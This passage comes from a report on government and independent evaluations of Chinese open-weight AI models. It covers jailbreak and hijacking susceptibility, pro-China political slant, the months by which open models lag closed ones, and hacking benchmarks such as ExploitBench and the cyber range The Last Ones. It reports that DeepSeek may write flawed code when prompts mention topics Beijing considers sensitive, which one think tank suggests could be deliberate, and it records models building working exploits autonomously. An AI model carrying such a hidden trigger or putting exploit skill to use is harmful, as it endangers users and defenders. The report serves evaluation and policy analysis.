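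Hartford was right that one American open-weight model is a weak basis for comparison. Llama and Mistral were missing, and he argued that open models generally have fewer layers of protection than closed ones. If so, CAISI attributed to DeepSeek a weakness that open-weight models share in general. The jailbreak results allow only a partial check, because NIST's summary doesn't list the American models behind the 8% figure. If gpt-oss was one of them and the figure is a simple average over at most four models, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of the requests. In that case, DeepSeek was much weaker against jailbreaks than at least one open-weight rival. If CAISI left gpt-oss out of this test, the results don't answer Hartford's objection.

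Hartford also objected that outsiders cannot reproduce the results of the private benchmarks CAISI built with universities and other federal agencies. This makes little difference to the main result, because all eight benchmarks in the table are public and they show the same large gap in hacking and a smaller one in programming.

The official presentation deserved more criticism than the measurements. CAISI called its results preliminary and wrote that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations", as MeriTalk reported. It added, in effect, that including a model in the report did not "assert its superiority" over any other. NIST's press release omitted these caveats and quoted Lutnick's claim that American AI "dominates". That claim fairly described GPT-5's hacking scores, but not V3.1's results against gpt-oss.

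Politicians used the assessment immediately. Representative Darin LaHood told Axios he hoped it would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. The best argument for such a ban is that DeepSeek's app sends data to China, but CAISI had not examined those transfers. The risk of hijacking is a good reason to keep DeepSeek's models out of government AI agents, wherever the models run.

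### Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI's next assessment was narrower. In November 2025 it tested Kimi K2 Thinking on hacking, programming, science and mathematics, and measured censorship and downloads. It published no results on cost, hijacking or jailbreaks, so its security findings about DeepSeek may not apply to Kimi. The published page has no statement from the Commerce Secretary, and its tone is drier than that of the DeepSeek assessment.

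CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, but the gains were uneven. Kimi solved 50.5% of CVE-Bench against V3.1's 36.7%, a large gain for three months, but did no better on Cybench and barely better at programming. It scored 93.1% on the SMT 2025 mathematics contest, more than GPT-5. It trailed both GPT-5 and Opus 4 on all three hacking and programming benchmarks, which require working through many steps with tools.

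Two months earlier, CAISI had used DeepSeek to represent Chinese AI. Now the most capable Chinese model was Kimi K2 Thinking, from a different company, and CAISI wrote that a growing number of Chinese developers were producing leading open-weight models. A government that monitored only DeepSeek would have missed this change. However, Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads in its first month as DeepSeek's R1 had in its own.

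### Chinese state narratives

There was no standard test of whether a model repeats the Chinese Communist Party's claims, so CAISI wrote one. According to Daily Security Review, CAISI asked the models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models did. TechRepublic reports that the rate for V3.1 was 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for American models.

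For Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI used a larger set of questions and measured the average share of party talking points that a model agreed with. For example, an answer that endorsed one of four official claims about Taiwan would score 25%. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, similar to R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. It scored 7% in English and close to zero in Spanish and Arabic. Because CAISI had changed the questions, these figures cannot be compared with the earlier ones for V3.1.

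CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights without the company's app, so the narratives it found came from the model, not from a filter in the app. A user who avoids DeepSeek's service will still get them. But R1 doesn't always follow the official line. In early 2025, the Internet Governance Project (2025) got it to call Xi Jinping a dictator and to describe concentration camps in Xinjiang, without any advanced jailbreaking. These were one researcher's conversations, so they don't establish how often R1 answers this way.

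The effect of language is better established. The China Media Project (2025) describes a test by SpeechMap.ai, which put 50 sensitive questions to several Chinese models in English, Chinese and, as a neutral control, Finnish. The models favoured the state's position more when asked in Chinese. This may be partly due to the text available in each language rather than anything the developers did. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested eleven chatbots, most of them Western, on ten false pro-China claims. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English, and NewsGuard blamed state-sponsored content on Mandarin-language websites.

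The broadest study came a year after CAISI's. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, written for the testing company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of political questions. He used five language settings, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately, and scored answers from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most). The main chart appears to rank R1 as the most pro-China model. Newer Chinese models varied widely. When asked whether China violates human rights, the small GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and cited extensive documentation. Some non-Chinese models also occasionally repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives.

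Ozerov's definition is wider than CAISI's. He counted an answer as pro-China if it agreed with an official position, described the government positively by Western liberal-democratic standards, or favoured government authority, so an answer could count without being false. CAISI looked for inaccurate or misleading claims, which is a better test of whether a model misinforms people, while Ozerov's definition is better at detecting slant in answers to questions of opinion.

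He also found that the way a model is used changes the result:

- Telling a model that a company in the United States was using it generally made its answers less favourable to China.
- Running Chinese models inside software for coding agents seemed to have the same effect, and they also refused less often.
- Some versions of Alibaba's Qwen models that other people had trained further were less pro-China, though the original slant still showed at times.
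- Forcing yes-or-no answers changed some results substantially, and the models reasoned more often about what the expected answer was.

A company can therefore reduce the slant with an instruction or extra training. It should then retest the model in the languages its customers speak, because Kimi K2 Thinking would have looked nearly neutral if tested only in English.

Refusals are a poor guide to political bias in Chinese models. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely did, and often gave the official position instead. Readers are less likely to notice an official position presented as an ordinary answer than a refusal.

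Hartford complained that CAISI had not tested American models for American bias. CAISI did ask American models its questions about China, but a buyer in Brazil or India would reasonably want to know about both American and Chinese bias. Later, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, gave ten commercial models from six companies identical political prompts about five countries with restrictive speech laws. According to Fortune (2026), American models sometimes behaved as though those laws applied to users in other countries.

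Political bias can also affect work that has little to do with politics. CEIAS, a Central European research institute on Asia, found that Kimi switched to party messaging in about a third of its answers on politically sensitive topics and DeepSeek in about a quarter, even when the question was about another country. Ozerov found that models doing routine tasks, including OpenAI's latest image model, inserted official terms that imply Taiwan is part of China.

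The security firm CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek was more likely to write flawed code when a prompt mentioned subjects Beijing considers sensitive, particularly repressed minorities. FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), from a Washington think tank that argues for a hard line on China, suggests that this could be deliberate. A higher rate of flaws doesn't establish intent, since training a model to avoid a subject could also make it worse at unrelated work whenever the subject comes up. In either case, the remedy for a company using the code is to check it for security flaws before running it.

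## Measuring how many months open models trail closed ones

CAISI's 2025 benchmark scores put DeepSeek V3.1 far behind American models in hacking and almost level in general knowledge, but they don't measure the overall gap. In May 2026, CAISI combined the results of many tests into one score for each model and converted the difference between scores into time. By this method, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own figures put it about two months behind.

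### From test results to a score

The method comes from school testing. Item response theory (IRT) takes a table of right and wrong answers and estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. It uses the simplest version of the theory, in which each model has a single ability, θ, and each task a single difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

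p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, 88% of the time when its ability is 2 units higher, and 12% of the time when it is 2 units lower.

Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so a computer calculates the values that best fit the recorded successes and failures. A task that even weak models solve gets a low difficulty, and a model that solves tasks most others fail gets a high ability. The models don't all have to take the same tests. If one model took tests A and B and another took B and C, their results on B put both on the same scale. CAISI needed this flexibility because its May analysis covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks but reported V4 Pro's results on only nine. One of the nine was CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking challenges.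 CAISI ran V4 Pro on some of them and used the fitted statistical model to estimate its score on the full set.

The fit determines only the differences between abilities. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted chances the same, so the zero point is arbitrary. CAISI also stretches the scale, as in chess ratings, so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). One unit of θ multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, so it equals 400 ÷ ln 10, or about 174 points.

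V4 Pro's score of 800 means nothing by itself, but its distance from the other scores does:

| Model | Score | Gap to V4 Pro | Odds compared with V4 Pro | Chance on a task V4 Pro solves half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | −51 | 0.75 times | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 199 | 3.1 times | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | 460 | 14.1 times | 93% |

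The last row comes from dividing the 460-point gap by 400 and raising 10 to that power, which gives 14.1. V4 Pro's odds of success are 1 on a task it solves half the time, so GPT-5.5's odds are 14.1 and its chance of success is 14.1 ÷ 15.1, or 93%.

An advantage this large on each task can look modest in a benchmark's average. Suppose a benchmark has three tasks, which V4 Pro solves 99%, 50% and 1% of the time. By the same formula, GPT-5.5 would solve them 99.9%, 93% and 12% of the time. The average rises only from 50% to 69%, because the easy task leaves little room for improvement and GPT-5.5 still fails the hard one most of the time.

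### From scores to months

CAISI next plots each model's score against its release date and fits a straight line to the frontier models, those that scored higher than every earlier model from the same country. In its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI started the line at OpenAI's o1, the point at which frontier models began to reason before answering. A Chinese model's lag is the horizontal distance from its point on the chart left to the American line, towards earlier dates. V4 Pro came out in late April 2026 and performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025.

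An error in a model's score causes an error in its estimated lag, and the faster American scores rise, the smaller that error is in months. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points more than V4 Pro and came out eight and a half months after GPT-5, which scored about the same as V4 Pro. American scores therefore rose by about 54 points a month. V4 Pro's score has a margin of error of 28 points either way, which at that rate is a little over half a month. If American models were improving half as fast, the same margin would be more than a month.

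The position of the line is also uncertain, so CAISI draws a band around it to show the range of straight lines that fit the data. Neither margin covers the uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks. Again assuming 50 points a month, if swapping one benchmark changed V4 Pro's score by 100 points, its lag would change by two months.

CAISI's chart compares models by country, which isn't quite the same as comparing open-weight with closed-weight models. A Chinese model with private weights, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, could count towards the Chinese line. The two comparisons give similar results as long as the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed-weight ones are American.

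A more important caveat is that V4 Pro may not have been the best open-weight model of its month. *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro both scored 54 on the firm's main index, while V4 Pro scored 52. The best open-weight model could therefore have trailed closed models by less than the eight months measured for V4 Pro.

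### Why DeepSeek's figures gave two months

According to DeepSeek's technical report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. There is no sign that DeepSeek inflated the scores themselves. CAISI reran the science test GPQA-Diamond and got DeepSeek's result. The two lags differ mainly because they come from different tests, as CAISI's own results (in percent) show:

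| Benchmark | Field | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench (held-out) | Programming | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | Abstract reasoning | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Programming | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97 | 92 | 100 |
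| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96 | 94 | 99 |

V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on four of the last six tests and trails it by one point and five points on the other two. If CAISI had used only these six, it would probably have agreed with DeepSeek that V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6. The longer lag comes from the first three tests, none of which appears in DeepSeek's report. On those, V4 Pro is 14 to 17 points behind Opus 4.6 and 33 to 39 behind GPT-5.5.

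Two of the three benchmarks are held-out, which fits the suspicion that V4 Pro's public scores are partly due to training on public tests. But the third, CTF-Archive-Diamond, is public, and V4 Pro did badly on it as well, so contamination can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek may have concentrated on the skills that better-known benchmarks measure, or chosen to report the tests on which its model did well. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked these three to make V4 Pro look bad.

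### Disputes over the method

Brand and Lambert (2026) objected in their open-model newsletter, *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, that these three benchmarks account for most of the gap and that each has a peculiarity. CAISI ran only part of the hacking test, outsiders can't inspect PortBench, and CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

CAISI's weighting makes the three disputed tests count for more. It gives five fields equal weight and splits each field's weight equally among its benchmarks. ARC-AGI-2 is the only listed test of abstract reasoning, so it gets a fifth of the total, while each mathematics contest gets a fifteenth. If only the nine tests in the table are counted, the three disputed ones carry half the weight. Their influence is probably greater than that, because the mathematics contests and GPQA-Diamond are close to saturated.

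That last point also counts against the objection. Without the three tests, CAISI would have had mostly exams that all the leading models nearly ace, and no statistical method can find a large gap in those scores. Adding harder tests in science and mathematics would be more useful than removing the ones that still separate the models.

CAISI's weighting, like any other, is a judgement about which abilities matter. A mathematics score is of little use to someone who wants to know whether a model can help with hacking, so CAISI also fits a separate scale using only the cyber benchmarks. On that scale, GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.6, which was then about four months old.

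A single ability score also doesn't show differences between fields. V4 Pro is about equal to Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics but far behind in hacking and abstract reasoning, whereas the score implies that Opus 4.6 has about three times V4 Pro's odds of success on every task. The eight-month lag is an average over fields. In some, V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by roughly nothing, and in others the lag is well over eight months.

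Brand and Lambert's other objection is that CAISI gives every model the same simple scaffold, whereas developers train their models to work in particular coding tools such as Claude Code. Better scaffolds and prompts written for each model would probably raise the scores of both open- and closed-weight models, so it is hard to say whether the lag would grow or shrink. Brand thinks the best open-weight models are closer to the closed ones in real use than Lambert thinks they are.

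Statisticians have doubts about using IRT on AI models at all. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data the standard methods were designed for. A school exam may have thousands of students who worked separately, while CAISI had 35 models, including several successive versions from the same company, which are likely to fail on the same tasks.

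### GLM-5.2 and the change of tests

In July, CAISI found GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released on December 11, 2025, six months before GLM-5.2 came out. V4 Pro had trailed by eight months, so the Chinese models seem to be catching up quickly. In less than two months, they had moved from the level of GPT-5 to that of a model four months newer.

The individual scores don't show such a jump. CAISI lists results for both Chinese models on eight benchmarks. GLM-5.2 did clearly better on the hacking challenges, scoring 39% to V4 Pro's 32%. On the other seven, the two models scored within about two points of each other, and V4 Pro was slightly ahead on PortBench and one of the mathematics contests.

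The set of tests had also changed. ARC-AGI-2, which had a fifth of the weight in May and on which V4 Pro did poorly, was not among the 15 benchmarks behind the July score. CAISI had added ExploitBench, on which it has no result for V4 Pro. Part of the improvement from eight months to six may therefore come from the change in tests and not from the models. Comparing the positions of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on the July chart gives a better measure of GLM-5.2's gain than using the May figure.

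### Other estimates

Researchers outside government have estimated the same lag, mostly from indexes that combine many benchmarks. Epoch AI uses its own, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Three other estimates started from scores that Artificial Analysis collects: *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026), and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) relies on METR's measurements of how long a task a model can complete with 50% success, based on the time a human expert needs for the task.

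| Source | Published | What it compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | about 8 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, four fields | about 6 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight model on each day from January to May, ECI | 4, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | GLM-5.2, Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 3.4 |
| Dborin | June 2026 | Average over 18 separate benchmarks | just under 5 |
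| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task completed | about 4.4 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 2.1 at release, 3.1 by December 3 |

CAISI found GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, while on the Artificial Analysis index it matched GPT-5.4, which is three months newer. Private tests probably explain at least part of the difference, because the index consisted mostly of public tests until October 2026. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder at raising public scores. Epoch AI warns that its own estimate of the lag may be too short for this reason. Version 5 of the index, published on October 27, is the first with a majority of private data, so lags calculated from it may be closer to CAISI's.

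Models with similar index scores can also differ widely on the hardest tests. In April 2026 the best open-weight model scored 54 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 60 for GPT-5.5. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, the three leading open-weight models scored between 4% and 12%, while GPT-5.5 scored 27%.

Estimates of the lag can differ even when they use the same index, so private tests don't explain all of the disagreement. Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6 on the ECI, just above GPT-5 (150.0) and below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). One method, which CAISI used when it compared V4 Pro with GPT-5, counts from the release of the closed model that the open one matches. By that method, K2.6 was more than eight months behind. Epoch AI counts from the last day on which the best closed-weight model was no better than the open one. If Gemini 3 Pro was the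 first to pass K2.6's score, that day was November 17, 2025, and the lag is only five months. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the time since a closed model roughly reached K2.6's level, and the second measures the time since one surpassed it.

Epoch AI's main estimate is more lenient still. It redraws its benchmark scores at random many times, recalculates the index each time, and treats an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the closed-weight one in at least 5% of the redraws. K2.6 could therefore count as level with a model that scores noticeably higher. This rule gives the average of four months. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score instead, the average rose to six months.

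The gap in scores suggests a still longer lag, of about seven months. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models were on average 8 ECI points behind, and the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Much of the apparent disagreement between Epoch AI's four months and CAISI's eight therefore comes from the rule for declaring two models equal. The stricter rule seems better for a headline figure, since a model that scores higher in only one redraw in twenty has probably not caught up.

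The two indexes also use different statistical models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes one that estimates each AI model's ability, each benchmark's difficulty, and how sharply scores on each benchmark rise with ability, so a benchmark that separates AI models poorly has less influence. CAISI's statistical model assumes that scores on all tasks rise equally sharply with ability. CAISI says it chose this approach because it is simple and predicts results well.

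The length of task that closed-weight models can manage has been doubling every 5.5 months, so Mozilla's estimated lag of 4.4 months means that they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight ones can. When the best closed-weight model can do a 12-hour task half the time, the best open-weight one can do a task of about seven hours at the same success rate. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, but its estimate is longer than two of the other estimates based on public data.

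The lag also varies by field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. In cyber capability, AISI reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten in its earlier internal tests.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

The lag grows each day until a better open-weight model comes out, and then it drops. In Raschka's calculation, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, 2026. By December 3, no open-weight model had done better, and the lag had grown to 93 days. An estimate made on the day of a big open-weight release will therefore be shorter than an average over several months, such as Epoch AI's.

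The evidence is mixed on whether the lag is growing over longer periods. Brand and Lambert noted that the lines on CAISI's May chart move apart. Epoch AI's average lag was three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and four months in early 2026. Raschka's figures for lag at release rose from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek R1, then fell to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro.

Dborin shows that a single index can easily mislead. On the main Artificial Analysis index, the lag had been shrinking since summer 2024, and a straight line fitted to it reached zero on December 3, 2026. He did not believe this forecast, and when he repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months. On the forecast date, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index.

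*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, rejects the idea of a continuous trend. It compares models separately within three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic) because benchmarks stop being informative within a few years. At the start of each era, a closed developer finds a new method and moves ahead, and then other developers work out how it was done. With each new era, the time open-weight models took to match that era's first closed-weight model halved.

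Three eras allow only two comparisons, which is little evidence for a rule. The finding also measures something different from CAISI's lag. Open-weight developers may match the first model of each era sooner than they did in the previous era, yet stay just as far behind the current leader if the leading closed-weight developer keeps improving just as fast. But Cloutier and colleagues make a good argument against fitting one straight line to years of models. If progress comes in bursts, a lag measured just after a burst will look alarming or reassuring depending on who has just released a model.

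### Models that nobody outside has seen

All these figures count from the day a closed-weight model became available. Developers usually have a model for some time before they release it, and they don't release some models at all. Epoch AI lists this as a second reason its estimate may be too short, and Raschka adds the same caution. If a company had used a model internally for three months before launch, and an open-weight model matched it four months after launch, the gap would be seven months when counted from the start of internal use.

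The right starting date depends on who will use the figure. Network defenders need the shorter lag, counted from the closed model's release, because they can't start preparing until the model is available to them. A government that wants to know how long a dangerous ability has existed needs the longer lag, counted from when the ability first appeared, and developers have those dates. CAISI could get some of that information through its agreements to test some models before release, but its published charts use release dates.

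## Tracking the cyber capabilities of open models

Governments have tested open-weight models for hacking more often than for any other dangerous ability, and in 2026 the results changed quickly. In July, neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 could use any of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser to take full control of the flawed program. GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published at the end of August, did so with seven. The leading American models had already averaged about 20.

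### Narrow tasks and cyber ranges

A narrow task tests one skill. Testers often build it as a "capture the flag" challenge, in which a deliberately flawed program hides a short piece of text and the model passes if it retrieves the text. A computer can grade the result, so testers can use dozens of tasks and repeat them many times. UK AISI sorts its tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them:

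| Level | Typical person who could solve the task | Tasks in the 2026 comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with technical training but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

A model that solves an expert task has not matched an expert at the whole job, because the testers have already chosen the target and made sure a solution exists.

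A cyber range tests whether a model can combine many skills in one long attack. UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps. The steps must be completed in order, so a model that gets stuck at step 11 is not tested on step 12.

Reliability matters much more in a long chain of steps than in a single task. A model that has a 95% chance of success at each step, and only one try, has a 0.95³², or about 19%, chance of completing a 32-step chain. With a 99% chance at each step, it would have a 72% chance. Real models can try again, and some steps are harder than others, but this effect is why two models with similar scores on narrow tasks can perform very differently on a cyber range.

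The Last Ones range is easier to attack than a well-defended network. It has no security staff or defensive software, and a model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The model also starts with access to the network, and the builders included a route to the end, whereas a real attacker would have to get in first and might find no route. The range is more like a small company's unmonitored network than a bank's network.

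### UK AISI's comparison

For its July 2026 study, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of the 70 narrow tasks and ten runs through The Last Ones. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The lag of four to seven months comes from these two comparisons, and is down from six to ten months for the open-weight models that AISI tested internally in 2025.

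AISI's summary gives the same range for DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag, which is generous. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, a model five months older, on the narrow tasks. But on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed-weight models at hacking, so its lag there was more than seven months. This hardly affects AISI's conclusion about open-weight models as a group, because an attacker who wanted the most capable one could choose GLM-5.2.

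GLM-5.2 also costs much more to run than V4-Pro: a run of 100 million tokens on the range cost about $46, almost 40 times as much as with V4-Pro, though about half as much as with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. On narrow tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. An attacker who wants the best open-weight model therefore gives up much of the savings that V4-Pro offers.

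AISI treated the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also couldn't tell from the number of steps why a model had stalled. The model may have lacked the security skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. In the second case, a user might get it further with a better scaffold, without teaching it anything about security.

The study did not settle whether open-weight models would soon match the newest closed-weight ones. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had recorded. GLM-5.2 had caught up only with earlier models.

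### Kimi K3 and ExploitBench

By then, testers needed harder benchmarks. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it found that no public test of developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program) was hard enough to measure the model's ability.

ExploitBench, a newer public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the fix, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The testing software then checks for 16 possible effects, ranging from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker make the program run any code they choose.

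CAISI reports the percentage of these effects that a model achieves across all 41 tasks, with 16 possible effects per task and 656 in total. A model that achieved only the four easiest effects on every task would score 25% without producing a complete exploit. The number of tasks on which a model reaches arbitrary code execution is therefore at least as informative as the overall score.

In a joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. According to NIST, K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20.

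On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten runs, apparently a first for an open-weight model. Its other nine runs ended at about step 15 on average. The two best closed-weight models completed the attack in six and seven of their ten runs.

One success in ten could be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. But on a real network, failed attempts might alert the defenders, which cannot happen on this range. K3's result is therefore most relevant to organisations that would not notice repeated failed attempts.

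K3's place in CAISI's overall cyber ranking is less certain, because it depends on ExploitBench alone and other tests can rank models differently. In CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2, Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench by 57% to 41%, but GPT-5.5 led by 71% to 66% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, the set of capture-the-flag challenges.

### Two scores for GLM-5.2

CAISI's July 8 report scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, but the joint assessment, published on July 23 and updated in August, scored it at 24%. CAISI has not explained the difference. The weights had not changed, so the cause must be chance, the settings or the way CAISI counted.

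A change in how CAISI counted repeated attempts may explain GLM-5.2's higher score in the joint assessment. The July 8 report gives a standard error of 0.9 points, which matches the usual formula if CAISI ran every task three times, averaged the results and treated each effect as a separate pass or fail (√(0.214 × 0.786 ÷ 1,968) ≈ 0.009). CAISI later scored GLM-5.3 on the best of three attempts at each task. If it had already switched to that method for the joint assessment, GLM-5.2's score would have risen even though the model had not improved.

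This is only a guess, and a new run with different settings could have had the same effect. For example, Japan's AI Safety Institute measured GLM-5.2 at 17.5%, then at 21.0% after changing how its software handled the model's reasoning. In any case, the 24% from the same assessment is the right comparison for K3's 32%, because using 21.4% would overstate K3's lead.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai published its own results when it announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. It reported that the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Baptista and Chen at Reuters. CAISI published an assessment on September 17, followed by Anthropic on September 29 and Japan's institute on October 30. The Japanese and CAISI scores come from 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), which gives them as points out of 16.

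| Model | CAISI, July 8 | UK AISI and CAISI, July 23 | Z.ai, August | CAISI, September | Japan's institute, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 24% | | | 21.0% |
| Kimi K3 | | 32% | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | | | | 32.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | | | | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | | | | |
| GLM-5.3 | | | 54.4% | about 61% | 52.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | | | 78.0% | | |

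Z.ai does not seem to have exaggerated. Japan's institute gave the model one attempt per task and got a score only two points lower than Z.ai's, while CAISI used the best of three attempts and got a higher one. Z.ai also published the result of a test on which its model was far behind, whereas DeepSeek's report on V4 Pro omitted such tests.

In the Japanese results, GLM-5.3 did much better than GLM-5.2. The grading software ran the code that each model submitted and observed the effect, so describing an attack would have earned no credit. The institute divides the effects into five levels. GLM-5.3 reached the highest level on eight tasks, seven of them by achieving arbitrary code execution, while Opus 4.8 reached it on one and GLM-5.2 on none. GLM-5.3 reached at least the middle level on 31 tasks, compared with 19 for Opus 4.8 and 5 for GLM-5.2.

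The whole test took GLM-5.3 about 74 hours and cost an estimated $679, or $16.57 per task. GLM-5.3 used more tokens than the other two models to achieve its first effect on a task, but its tokens are cheaper, so this cost $3.70 on average, about half as much as with Opus 4.8.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders. They found that both models were strong at building complete exploits without human help. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers and governments come to see open release as dangerous. But government figures support the comparison, at least on ExploitBench, where CAISI gave Mythos Preview 57% in July, between the two government scores for GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues also cite CAISI's finding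 that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

GLM-5.3 looks less advanced in long attacks. It completed three of thirteen simulated attacks in Irregular's testing, and those three required it to work across several machines and recover from failed approaches. According to Pogorelec, Irregular saw closed-weight models begin to make this kind of progress with GPT-5.2. That model is eight months older than GLM-5.3.

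Z.ai's own timed test of attack development also suggests that GLM-5.3 benefits less from extra time than Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, a gain of 24%. Mythos 5 went from 181 to 247, a gain of 36%.

Z.ai achieved all this by giving the base model of GLM-5.2 more reinforcement learning rather than building a new base model, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. A government that watched only for larger models would have missed the improvement. Other well-funded groups could in principle train the published weights further in the same way, although they might lack Z.ai's training tasks or computing power.

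### How fast open-weight models are improving

The best open-weight models became much better at hacking during the summer of 2026. In the Japanese tests, GLM-5.3 scored two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2, which was two months older. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 roughly matched one of the April advances within five months, which partly answered the question that AISI had left open in July.

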